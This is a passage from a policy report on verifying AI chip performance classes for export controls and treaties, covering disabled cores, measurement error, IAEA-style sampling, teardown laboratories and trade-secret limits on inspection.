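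Even a full model name may not identify a chip's performance rating. Epoch AI lists the 950PR at 2,000 teraFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic. TrendForce cites reports that Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, delivers 1,560 teraFLOPS, with 112 gigabytes of memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second. Both memory figures are seven eighths of the 950PR's usual ones, which would happen if an eighth of the memory were missing or switched off. The first rating gives a TPP of 8,000 and the second gives 6,240. Both are in the upper tier, but a threshold of 7,000 would separate them.

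Chipmakers also switch off working units to make a slower product for a cheaper market or to comply with an export rule. How they do it determines who can switch the units back on.

### Units switched off by fuses

An electronic fuse is a tiny structure on the die that a strong current alters permanently. After testing a die, the maker blows a pattern of fuses that records which units to keep switched off. The chip reads the pattern each time it starts.

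Package inspection can't reveal such a limit, because the chip looks the same from outside. In a die photograph, the switched-off cores look like all the others, and a performance test measures only the cores that respond. An inspector therefore needs both a die photograph to count all the cores and a timing test, like the one Shan and Patel ran on the 950PR, to count those in use. If the 910B4 contains the 25-core die in the photographs that Tom's Hardware presented, five of its cores are switched off.

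Finding out whether those five cores work is much harder. One bad connection among millions can ruin a core, and an analyst would have little chance of finding it. Suppose the maker in the example above sells dies with 24 or 25 good cores as its top models and dies with 20 to 23 as a 20-core model. On average, three of the five cores switched off in the 20-core chips would be faulty and two would work, and about nine in ten of these chips would have at least one working core switched off. At a clock rate of 1.5 GHz, the 910B4's performance density is just below the upper tier's threshold of 5.92, and a 21st core would raise it to 6.2.

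Of the ways to switch off part of a chip, blowing fuses is the hardest to reverse, because nobody can practically repair a blown fuse inside a finished chip. However, a fuse only stores a setting, and the designer decides how the chip responds to it. A maker planning to cheat could include spare fuses that cancel the blown ones, or let the firmware ignore the blown ones. To rule this out, an inspector would have to trace the circuit from the fuses to the cores, which is far more work than counting cores.

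### Limits in firmware and drivers

Firmware is the software stored on the board that starts the chip and sets its clock rate and voltage. Both the firmware and the driver can hold the clock down, leave cores idle or slow particular calculations. Die imaging and package inspection would not reveal these limits. A performance test would measure the reduced performance, but a chip limited by fuses would give much the same result. The maker can remove the limits from every chip in use by releasing new software, without physical access to them.

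Many chips accept only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature. This stops customers from removing a limit, but the maker can still sign a new version without the limit. The signature check therefore doesn't help an inspector who is worried about the maker or the maker's government.

A software limit can also fail by accident. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, to keep them available to gamers. Soon afterwards, Nvidia released a driver that removed the limit on some of them. Nvidia said this was a mistake and withdrew the driver, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it.

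Intel's Alder Lake processors, from 2021, could perform a group of instructions for doing arithmetic on many numbers at once. Intel first disabled these instructions through microcode, a form of firmware inside the processor, and later fused them off, as CSET describes in an article on general-purpose processors. A test would have found the instructions missing in both cases, but a software change could have restored them on the earlier processors.

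### Missing memory stacks and links

A missing part is the easiest limit to see. An X-ray image of the 910B4's package should show two working memory positions where related chips have four, and a CT scan can reveal a shorter memory stack. A performance test would also show the lower bandwidth. Only the die photograph is misleading, because it shows connection circuits for every stack the design supports.

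Package inspection can still fail if the maker leaves a faulty memory stack in place, because it looks the same as a working one. Filling the memory with data would reveal the difference.

Each HBM stack has thousands of microscopic joints, so in practice only a packaging factory could add a stack to a finished package. Building new chips would usually be easier. A missing stack is therefore a more secure limit than any in software, and an inspector can confirm that it is missing without the maker's help.

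Whether a missing link between chips can be added later depends on what is missing. A technician can fit a connector or cable to the board, but if the die lacks the circuits for the link, only a new die can provide them. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its 2023 rule that a step as simple as inserting a card into a slot could bring a computer up to the controlled level, and said it would treat that step as "development" or "production". One company had warned the Bureau that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade an installation after the sale, so a buyer's statement at purchase would soon be out of date.

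### How Nvidia reduced its chips for China

The first American rule on AI chips applied only to chips that combined high throughput with fast links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips that reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and that "have or are programmable to have" a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800. A Chinese distributor listed the chip's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100, according to *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, Reuters, 2022). An analyst described the A800 as a repackaged A100. The A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each, so 400 corresponds to eight links.

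Nvidia said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, which addresses the word "programmable" in the rule. The other four links would count if firmware had disabled them and could turn them on again, but not if fuses had disabled them permanently. The chip's class thus depended on how the links were disabled, which neither a die photograph nor a speed test could establish.

Outsiders had to rely on Nvidia's statement that the A800's hardware ensured compliance, reported in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that Nvidia had used a lock similar to its cryptocurrency mining limiter. CSET says Nvidia disabled interconnect channels or cores to make the A800 and its other reduced chips, but does not explain how Nvidia kept them disabled.

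Nvidia made the H800 from the faster H100, again by cutting the link speed. The A800 and H800 both moved into the controlled class in October 2023, when the Bureau removed link speed from the test. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia listed both chips among the affected products in a filing that month. The A800 has the same matrix units and clock rate as the A100, so its TPP is also 4,992. After the rule change, an inspector would have had to count matrix units instead of links, although the chips themselves were the same.

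To comply with the new rule, Nvidia had to reduce arithmetic performance itself. The H20's 148 teraFLOPS are 15 percent of the H200's 989.5. CSET lists the H20 among chips with disabled parts but doesn't say how many cores remain active. An inspector could find out with a timing test. If the H20 had about 15 percent as many active cores as the H200, switching off cores would explain the whole reduction. If it had many more, something must also be limiting the clock rate or the work each core does per cycle, and the inspector would need to know whether fuses or firmware imposed that limit.

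Defects probably don't explain such a large cut. At the 10 percent failure rate used above, almost no die would lose even half of its cores, so Nvidia probably switched off a large amount of working silicon to make the H20.

### Rating the silicon or rating the product

An agreement has to specify whether a chip's class depends on what its silicon could do or on what the product does as shipped. The American technical notes use the theoretical maximum but don't cover switched-off units. In practice, the United States rates the product. It left the H20 outside both tiers, although the H200, which uses the same die design, is far inside the upper one. The laboratory tests required since January 2026 also rate the product, because they can measure only the units that respond. CSET likewise uses the advertised clock rate to classify general-purpose processors, even though owners can sometimes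 run them faster.

Rating the silicon would count capability that a maker could unlock later. A stock of 100,000 chips like the H20, limited only by firmware, would have the arithmetic throughput of about 15,000 H200s. If every unit on the dies worked, an update could raise this to the equivalent of 100,000 H200s without any new chips crossing a border. Silicon ratings would also save work, because all products with the same die would have the same rating. After photographing one die, the inspector would only have to confirm that the others matched.

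But rating chips by what their silicon could do would overrate dies that can never reach that performance. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discusses a Korean report that can be translated to mean either that four out of five 910B processors were unusable, or that four out of five had defects but could still work with some cores disabled or at a lower clock rate. If the second translation is right, a silicon rating would overstate what most of Huawei's dies could do. Makers would have to scrap such dies, sell them as controlled goods, or pay for a separate, smaller design. The parties would also have to agree on a clock rate for the calculation, since the silicon doesn't determine one.

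Rating the product avoids these problems. It reflects what the buyer can do with the chip on the day it arrives, and it lets makers sell partly defective dies honestly. But the classification is correct only while the limit stays in place. That is a safe assumption for a missing memory stack and a fairly safe one for a fuse. If the limit is in firmware on a rival state's chips, the inspector would have to trust the state under inspection not to remove it.

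The American formula for performance density actually mixes the two approaches. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) says that the area of the whole logic die counts, including its on-chip memory. Switching off cores therefore lowers the TPP but leaves the area unchanged. At 1.5 GHz, the 910B4 stays out of the upper tier by a margin of only about 1.4 square millimetres of silicon, while each core on the original Ascend 910 took up 5.7. The 910B4 would be in the upper tier if the area of its unused cores didn't count. (The same guidance counts every level when a maker stacks logic on logic, which answers part of the question raised by the Kirin 9050 Pro.)

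American controls on encryption suggest a compromise. They cover a product if its encryption is usable or "can be activated by any means other than secure 'cryptographic activation'", which is a lock that the manufacturer controls. The manufacturer must supply details on request so that officials can check. A chip agreement could similarly count every unit on the die unless the maker proves that the unit is permanently disabled. Fuses and missing parts would then lower a chip's rating, but firmware limits would not. The agreement would have to drop the exemption for manufacturer-controlled locks, because that exemption assumes that officials trust the manufacturer more than the customer.

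An agreement could also accept switched-off units only up to the share that defects might plausibly explain. The 910B4, with a fifth of its cores off, would probably pass, and the H20 would not. The parties would need to know the maker's defect rates to set that share.

The table shows how much depends on the choice. It assumes that a test reaches the product's full rating and, except in the last row, that the person analyzing the die photograph knows the clock rate. It also assumes that the H20 shares the H200's die design and that all 910B models use the same die.

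| Chip and line | Die imaging | Performance test | Opposite verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, 2022 rule | 600 GB/s over 12 links: controlled | 400 GB/s: permitted | yes |
| A800, 2023 rule | TPP 4,992 or more: upper tier | TPP 4,992: upper tier | no |
| H20, 2023 rule | TPP at least 15,832: upper tier | TPP 2,368: outside both tiers | yes |
| Ascend 910B3, 2023 rule | 25 cores, TPP 5,898: upper tier | 20 cores, TPP 4,718: upper tier | no |
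| Ascend 910B4 at 1.5 GHz, 2023 rule | 25 cores, TPP 4,915: upper tier | 20 cores, TPP 3,932: lower tier | yes |
| Ascend 910B4, imaginary memory limit of 1,000 GB/s | circuits for four stacks, 1,600 GB/s: over | two stacks, 800 GB/s: under | yes |
| Ascend 910B1, 2023 rule, analyst assumes 1.0 GHz | TPP 3,277: lower tier | TPP about 6,000: upper tier | yes |

The 910B1 is the only chip in the table that gets a higher class from testing than from imaging. The test itself resolves that disagreement by showing that the analyst assumed too low a clock. An X-ray of the package would resolve the disagreement in the memory row. For the A800 under the 2022 rule, the H20 and the 910B4's cores, the inspector has to establish what keeps the unused units off, and repeating either measurement would not help with that.

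## Classification errors near the line and across a shipment

Once the parties to an agreement have settled which units and clock rate count, and whether to rate the silicon or the product, measurement error can still lead to a wrong verdict. How often it does depends on the size of the error compared with the chip's distance from the line.

### From measurement error to error rate

OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental organisation for legal measurement, explains the standard calculation. The inspector divides the distance to the limit by the standard uncertainty of the measurement:

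z = (limit − measured value) ÷ uncertainty

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the inspector knew little about the chip beforehand, z determines the chance that the true value lies on the other side of the limit. That chance is 50 percent when the measured value is exactly at the limit, 16 percent when it is one uncertainty away, 2.3 percent at two and 0.1 percent at three.

An inspector can wrongly pass fewer chips by adding a guard band, a margin just below the limit where a result doesn't count as a pass. If the band is two uncertainties wide, any chip that passes has at most a 2.3 percent chance of being over the limit. Traffic police put the band above the limit because they want to be sure before they punish anyone. In OIML's example, police using a radar with an uncertainty of 2 percent on a road with a 100 km/h limit need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9 percent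 sure that the driver was speeding.

An agreement could use a band on each side of the line, as in the uranium example. Wider bands lead to fewer wrong verdicts but more undecided cases, and someone has to decide what happens to the undecided chips. If they may not be shipped, a maker could be barred from shipping a legal chip because the inspector's instrument is imprecise.

OIML adds that the overall number of errors also depends on what the producer makes. Inspectors have few chances to be wrong when a factory's products rarely come close to the limit. Chipmakers who design for an export rule make chips close to the limit, so inspectors have more chances to misclassify them.

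### The H200 and the H20

Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 line, so even a crude method classifies it correctly. Suppose an inspector times some matrix multiplications and divides the measured rate by the average share of peak that such tests reach. That share ranged from 47 to 88 percent in the published tests, so the estimate would have an uncertainty of about 23 percent. The gap between the H200 and the line would be three times that uncertainty, and the inspector would place the chip below the line about once in 800 attempts. The inspector doesn't need the estimate, though, because the measured rate alone proves a TPP far above 4,800.

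The H20 is much harder to classify because its TPP of 2,368 is just below the threshold of 2,400. The table shows the results an inspector could expect at different uncertainties, assuming normally distributed errors. The last three columns use a guard band of twice the uncertainty on each side of the threshold.

| Uncertainty | Measures over 2,400 | Cleared | Undecided | Wrongly found over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
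| 23% | 48% | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| 2% | 25% | 9% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9% | 26% | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 76% | 24% | negligible |
| 0.25% | negligible | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | negligible |

With the crude method, the verdict is close to chance. A guard band removes most of the wrong verdicts, but almost every test is inconclusive until the uncertainty falls below 1 percent. To clear the H20 about 98 times in 100, the gap between the chip and the limit has to be four times the uncertainty, two for the guard band and two for the scatter of the readings, which requires an uncertainty of about 0.34 percent. Mass spectrometry is more precise than this on uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, which is about as close to its own limit as the H20 is, but no published throughput test is nearly that precise.

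Other chips besides the H20 also fall close to the thresholds. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists it with two smaller data-centre chips that Nvidia reportedly prepared for China after the October 2023 rule. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a performance density of 3.13, about 2 percent below the density threshold of 3.2. The L2's density of 5.2 would put it in the lower tier if its TPP reached 1,600, but its TPP is 1,544. Fierce Electronics quotes SemiAnalysis's description of the three chips as "perfectly straddling the line". With an uncertainty of 2 percent and no guard band, an inspector would wrongly put the L20 over its threshold about 13 percent of the time and the L2 about 3 percent.

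### Counting cores instead of timing the chip

An inspector can do much better by checking each factor in the formula used for die photographs separately. The number of active cores is a whole number, so a correct count has no error. The work per core is also a whole number, usually one that fits a regular grid. Only the clock rate varies continuously, and an inspector can check it against an external clock to within 0.01 percent.

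Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that 78 of the 144 cores on the H20's die are active, based on an entry in Geekbench's benchmark results database. The H200 has 132 active cores, so the difference in core count would reduce the H20's throughput to 59 percent of the H200's. Its throughput is only 15 percent of the H200's, so the core count doesn't explain a further reduction by a factor of about four.

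Nvidia must have cut the matrix work each core does per cycle, apparently from the H200's 2,048 multiply-accumulates to 512. A slower clock alone can't explain that factor, because the H20 would have to run at only 0.46 GHz. Wccftech also lists 44 teraFLOPS for 32-bit arithmetic, which the general-purpose units perform, and 78 cores would need a clock of about 2.2 GHz to reach that. This is faster than Nvidia normally runs these cores, so one of the published figures may be slightly wrong, but not by enough to allow a clock anywhere near 0.46 GHz.

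On that assumption, the H20 reaches its rated TPP of 2,368 at 1.853 GHz and would reach 2,400 at 1.878 GHz. The gap is still only 1.3 percent, but it is now more than a hundred times the error in the clock measurement.

Errors in the other two factors are less likely to change the verdict. Each core contributes about 30 to the TPP, so an inspector who counted one core too many would get 2,398 and still reach the right verdict. For the work per core, the inspector can measure single instructions and round up to the next regular size, as in the 910C example. A reading of 450 would be 12 percent too low, but it would still round up to 512.

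A maker could defeat this rounding by making the matrix units pause every few cycles, which would produce an unusual average. The inspector would then have to find out what causes the pause and whether the maker can remove it, just as with switched-off cores. The clock check also verifies only the chip's rated speed, not the highest speed it could be set to.

### Are AI chips easy to tell apart?

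Some proposals for an AI treaty assume that classification is simple. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a draft treaty. Its notes, on the website If Anyone Builds It, acknowledge that factories make AI chips and smartphone chips with some of the same processes, but call the chips themselves "easily differentiated". The notes say inspectors could recognise current AI chips by features such as large HBM capacity and specialised matrix units, but add that chip designs would change over time.

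The table applies these two markers to five products. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090, a gaming card, at about 330 teraFLOPS in dense 16-bit arithmetic. The phone processor is hypothetical and performs 50 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers.

| Product | HBM | Matrix units | TPP | Class under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | yes | yes | 15,832 | upper tier |
| H20 | yes | yes | 2,368 | outside both tiers |
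| L20 | no | yes | 1,912 | outside both tiers |
| RTX 4090 | no | yes | about 5,280 | upper tier |
| Phone processor | no | small | 400 | outside both tiers |

The claim holds for phones. A phone processor has no HBM, and this one has a fortieth of the H200's TPP, so an inspector could hardly confuse the two.

Gaming cards can be misclassified. The RTX 4090 has no HBM, yet its TPP is higher than the A100's, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* describes it as only just on the banned side of the 2023 rule. An inspector who looked for HBM would let it through. The L20 has no HBM either, although Nvidia designed it for data centres. It uses the same die design as the RTX 4090, so a die photograph would show the same matrix units in both, even though they are in different classes.

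The H20 has both markers, HBM and matrix units, and is still outside both tiers. The markers identify a type of chip, but a numerical line divides chips of that type, so the markers can't replace a measurement near the line.

The draft treaty may not need such a measurement for every chip, because it relies more on adding up computing power than on a threshold for each chip. A closely related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let owners keep chips equivalent to at most 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. By TPP, an H20 would count as 0.15 of an H100, so the limit would be about 107 H20s. An error of 2 percent in the H20's TPP would change that limit by about two chips, and the limit would give designers no reason to keep a chip's TPP just below 2,400.

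But a total still needs a rule for which chips to count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect verification to involve labelling certain chips as "AI chips" and excluding the rest, as American export controls do. A label that required HBM would exclude RTX 4090s, although 48 of them have the same TPP as 16 H100s. They would be less useful for training a large model, because their memory and the links between them are slower. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimates that inspecting data-centre chips would cost about the same as states have accepted for nuclear inspections, or less. That estimate assumes that commodity chips offer no loophole, an assumption the RTX 4090 gives reason to doubt.

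Most of the world's chips are easy to classify, so a treaty that only had to separate phone chips from accelerators would be easy to verify. Gaming cards are harder to classify, and products that a maker has designed to fall right at a classification line are harder still.

### How many chips to check

A shipment may contain thousands of chips, and the inspector has to decide how many to examine. Suppose it holds N chips, of which d violate the agreement, and the inspector picks n at random. Any particular violating chip stays out of the sample with a probability of about 1 − n/N. The chance that all d of them stay out, which statisticians call β, is then

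β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this formula to plan its inspections. Its manual of statistical methods tells inspectors to always round up and gives a slightly more accurate version for cases where d is not small compared with N.

Suppose a shipment of 10,000 chips contains 100 violating ones, and an inspector accepts a 5 percent chance of missing them all. The IAEA formula gives a sample size of 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^0.01) ≈ 295.1, which rounds up to 296 chips. The exact calculation, which accounts for the inspector not picking the same chip twice, gives 294. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA formula never exceeds the exact number by more than three in cases relevant to nuclear inspections.

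The sample size depends much more on the share of violating chips than on the size of the shipment:

| Chips in shipment | Violating chips | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 296 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,589 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 |

If all 296 chips pass, the inspector can conclude only that the shipment probably contains fewer than 100 violating chips, not that it has none. NAPPO, North America's plant protection organisation, makes the same point about inspecting cargo: "Sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent."

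The parties therefore have to agree on how many violating chips would matter. Nuclear inspectors get the equivalent number by dividing the amount of material whose loss they want to detect by the amount in each item. In the IAEA's example, a plant has 12,000 items of 20 kilograms each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms. An operator would have to empty 75 items to remove that much, so the sample-size formula gives a sample of 470 items.

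An agreement on chips could start from an amount of computing power in the same way. If anyone may keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, an inspector might want to detect 16 chips of that class hidden among 10,000 slower ones. That would take a sample of 1,708, more than a sixth of the shipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sets no minimum sample for the laboratory tests it has required since January 2026. If 100 out of 10,000 chips were in violation, a laboratory that tested ten would have about a 10 percent chance of picking even one of them.

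A smuggler gains little by dividing the violating chips among several shipments if the inspector samples each shipment as if it held all of them. Suppose each of ten shipments holds 10,000 chips, ten of which are violating. An inspector who samples 296 chips from each shipment would miss the violating chips in any given shipment 74 percent of the time, but would miss them in all ten only 5 percent of the time. The inspector would have to examine 2,960 chips in total.

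### Picking a bad chip and recognising it

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every violating chip in the sample. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) separates the probability of selecting a bad item from the probability of identifying it. If a test identifies a violating chip with probability p, the inspector needs to sample about n ÷ p chips. A test that identifies a violating chip half the time would raise the sample from 296 to 591. If p is close to zero, even testing the whole shipment may not be enough.

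False alarms also add up. If an inspector measured 296 legal H20s with an uncertainty of 2 percent and rejected every chip with a reading over 2,400, about 74 would fail. The IAEA raises an alarm only when a measurement differs from the declared value by more than three standard deviations, as Bevill and colleagues explain. Under that rule, fewer than half of inspections of 296 legal chips would produce a false alarm. The rule also lowers p, because a chip only slightly over its declared value will often go undetected.

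Testing many chips doesn't remove errors that they all share. If the 2 percent uncertainty came only from random errors, averaging 296 readings would reduce it to about 0.12 percent, which is easily precise enough to classify the H20. But when a slow library holds every chip to 73 percent of its peak, the average is also 73 percent of the peak.

The choice between destroying chips and running them mainly affects cost. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, taking apart 296 chips would destroy about $9 million of hardware, or 3 percent of the shipment's value, and taking apart 1,708 would destroy $53 million. Running the chips leaves them fit for sale. If each test took an hour, an eight-chip server could test 296 in 37 hours. However, running a chip doesn't reveal its die area, transistor shape or any cores that are switched off.

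### Cheap tests for many chips, teardown for a few

Nuclear inspectors combine rough measurements of many items with precise measurements of a few, because a cheat can take a lot of material from a few items or a little from many. In the IAEA's example, an operator could empty 75 items, which a rough check would notice, or take a fifth of the material from each of 375 items, which a rough check might miss. But the second option leaves five times as many bad items, so inspectors need to measure only 96 items precisely instead of 470. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) extends the formula to a series of measurements, each more sensitive than the last and applied to fewer items.

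Someone cheating with chips has a similar choice. Hiding 100 H200s in a shipment of 10,000 H20s would add about 1.35 million to the shipment's total TPP, as would raising the TPP of every chip from 2,368 to about 2,503. In the first case, an inspector has to examine many chips, but a quick test would easily identify an H200 because it is several times as fast as an H20. In the second, a quick test might reveal nothing because all the chips are equally fast, but a careful examination of any one of them would expose the violation.

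The plan below, devised for this report, illustrates how an inspector could cover both cases for a shipment of 10,000 chips. No inspectorate uses it. Each stage after the first examines a random sample of the chips from the previous stage, plus any that looked suspicious.

| Chips | Examination | What it has a 95% chance of finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | read the labels and part numbers | careless substitutions only (no calculated rate) |
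| 296 | time matrix multiplications, fill the memory with data | 100 or more chips much faster than the rest |
| 30 | X-ray the package, count the active cores, check the clock | a smaller excess in at least 1,000 chips |
| 3 | photograph the die, cut a cross-section | a different design in at least 63% of the chips |

The percentages assume that an inspector who picks a violating chip always recognises the violation. This is reasonable in the second row if the fast chips are a minority. Ordinary variation between units reaches about 14 percent, so a chip that runs 50 percent faster than most of the others on the same software stands out, even if nobody knows the true peak performance.

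Verification destroys only three chips, at a cost of about $94,000. Three is the smallest sample the IAEA manual recommends for precise measurements. A sample of this size is enough to check the declared design, but not to find a few dies of another kind.

Huawei's mix of TSMC and SMIC dies makes this weakness more serious. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. A shipment from the changeover could contain both kinds, and three chips picked at random might all have dies from the same foundry. The inspector should therefore sort the chips by date code and any visible differences, and take apart some from each group. Bevill and colleagues describe the same practice for nuclear material, where inspectors sort similar items into groups before sampling.

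A 95 percent chance of detection is also hard to achieve. Bevill and colleagues give the example of an enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders, using invented figures that they call representative. Inspectors measure 137 cylinders with three methods of increasing precision. If the plant cheats in the way that is hardest to detect, they have only an 11 percent chance of catching it. Such odds may still deter states if inspections are frequent and the penalty is severe.

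Larger samples can't fix one gap in the plan. If firmware limits 100 of the chips and fuses limit the rest, p is close to zero for those 100 in every examination in the table.

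## Laboratories, access and trade secrets

Any sampling plan needs a laboratory whose results both sides accept, and no such laboratory exists for AI chips. The companies that have published the most about the inside of Huawei's chips are Canadian and American. China has banned one of them from doing business there, and the American testing rule of January 2026 accepts only laboratories headquartered in the United States.

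### The companies that take chips apart

TechInsights grew out of MOSAID, an Ottawa company that began dissecting memory chips in the 1980s. MOSAID spun off that business in 1989, and the new company merged with Chipworks, another Ottawa firm, in 2016. Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move* reports that TechInsights had about 400 employees when it bought the market research firm VLSI.

TechInsights makes its money by telling clients what is inside other companies' products. According to CVC's *TechInsights acquires Strategy Analytics* (2022), a notice from one of its owners, it sells syndicated reports to the world's largest companies. Oakley Capital, whose fund bought a majority stake in 2022, says that 65 percent of revenue is recurring and that TechInsights helps clients prove the value of their patents. That work can mean finding a client's invention in a competitor's chip. A state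 would have reason to object if the laboratory inspecting its chips could later use what it saw for a patent client.

SemiAnalysis has since opened a competing laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon, which took 18 months to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. The Kirin 9030 teardown was its first public report. By then the laboratory had earned money from work on data-centre chips, including an optical component for a major TSMC customer. It also does custom teardowns on commission.

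Ahmad and Wagner also write that TechInsights' private equity owners are selling the company and have invested too little in equipment. That claim comes from a competitor, and Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has officially confirmed it. A change of owner would matter to an inspectorate because TechInsights' past work on other chips let it identify the Kirin 9006C so quickly.

There is less public evidence about government laboratories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute have published X-ray images of chips, but as part of research on imaging methods rather than as inspections. Patel and colleagues said the US government had obtained Ascend accelerators, which suggests it has access to a laboratory that can examine them.

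SemiAnalysis refers potential clients to its sales staff instead of quoting a price. The cost includes both the laboratory's fee and the value of the chips it destroys.

The dates of published findings give a rough idea of how long analysis takes. One of the Kirin 9030 phones contained memory packaged in early November 2025. TechInsights identified the processor's new manufacturing process in December and published a fuller analysis in March. SemiAnalysis published its measurements in mid-June, about seven months after the date on the memory. A laboratory can recognise a new process within weeks, but a detailed account may take months. Laboratories may spend some of that time finding a sample or finishing other jobs, so an inspectorate with its own laboratory and a right to samples could be faster.

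### China's ban on TechInsights

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce added TechInsights to its Unreliable Entity List, citing national security. The listing bars the company from doing business with organisations or individuals in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). Gülen (2025) reports in *What did TechInsights find in Huawei’s chips to get banned by China?* that Chinese organisations also may not share information with it.

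The ban may have been only partly retaliation for the teardown. It came soon after TechInsights published its findings on Huawei's Ascend 910C, but the ministry listed several other companies the same day, including drone suppliers, and MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) notes that China also tightened its export controls on rare earths.

The findings were so sensitive because of where the parts came from. TechInsights' earlier discovery of TSMC dies in the 910B led to a possible $1 billion fine for TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*. An inspector will often discover a die's origin, even though classification doesn't require it. China would have good reason to refuse inspections if each one could also be used to investigate how Huawei got round sanctions. An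 agreement could forbid inspectors to report where parts came from, but they would still know, and would sometimes need to know in order to look up the memory's rated speed.

TechInsights kept examining Chinese chips after the ban, and published its first Kirin 9030 findings two months later. Anyone can buy a phone and send it to TechInsights in Ottawa. Accelerators are harder to get because Huawei sells them mainly to data centres, and a Chinese data centre that passed one to TechInsights would now be breaking the ban.

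### Getting the right chips

Commercial laboratories examine whatever chips they can obtain. One advantage for verification is that the maker doesn't know which unit will be examined and can't prepare it. But chips from the market are not a random sample, and nobody can document where they have been since they left the factory. A maker who disliked the result could say that the chip was counterfeit or altered.

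Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control describes how inspectors could choose the chips to examine. Every AI chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner would declare its location. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, pick identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. An operator might falsely claim that a chosen chip had just left the building. To prevent this, rules could require facilities to keep each chip for a minimum period between receiving and shipping it. Cameras would monitor the chips in storage and in transit.

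The identifier must be hard to copy or move to another chip. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret digital key that could serve as one, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points to serious doubts about how well such keys are protected. It mentions a much simpler alternative, adhesive glitter. The random pattern of the flakes is hard to reproduce, so a photograph of it identifies the object underneath. An inspector could put glitter on a board when selecting it, photograph the pattern and seal the board in a container. The laboratory would compare the pattern with the photograph before opening the chip's package.

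Even perfect custody protects a chip only after an inspector collects it, so a maker could fill its declared stock with slow chips and sell faster ones elsewhere under the same name. Inspectors could check for this by buying a few units on the open market and comparing them with the sealed ones.

### What a teardown gives away

Each examination reveals more than the inspector needs for classification.

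| Examination | What the inspector needs from it | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray of the package | number of dies and memory stacks | packaging design |
| Photograph of the die | area, number of cores | floor plan of the whole chip |
| Cross-section | whether the transistors are planar | feature spacings, materials, manufacturing steps |
| Tracing the circuit from the fuses to the cores | whether disabled cores can be switched back on | security circuits |
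| Running the chip | throughput, number of active cores | behaviour of the maker's drivers and compiler |

Analysts can also draw conclusions about the industry behind a chip. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of standard cells in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC's customers commonly use two on N6, a compact set and a faster one. They took this as a sign that SMIC has fewer customers and that China's chip-design software is more limited. Such findings would interest a competitor or an intelligence agency, but they aren't relevant to a chip's class.

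A teardown gives away little if the chip is already on sale, because a competitor can buy one and cut it open. It gives away more if a state makes the chip only for its own use or a company has not yet released it. Inspecting the factory would be even more sensitive. Harack and colleagues expect foundries, chip designers and their governments to resist joint inspection of production because trade secrets help keep companies like TSMC and Nvidia ahead.

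Detailed inspection of the silicon could also weaken another method of verification. Some proposals for tracking AI chips rely on each chip proving its location with a secret key. As Scher and Thiergart explain, anyone who extracted the key could hide the chip's location by making another device pass for it. A laboratory that traced the security circuits of a few chips might learn how to extract the keys from thousands of others.

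### Limiting what inspectors learn

Nuclear inspectors have long worked close to secret equipment without seeing all of it. Baker describes how they counted the warheads on a missile under New START, a US-Russian treaty on long-range weapons. The host opened the front of the missile but left a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count the bulges without seeing the design. In other cases, inspectors measured or weighed an object from the outside. Harack and colleagues write that negotiators would have to devise equivalents for AI hardware before and during the talks. That could take a long time, given that the verification protocol of the 1991 START treaty ran to 500 pages.

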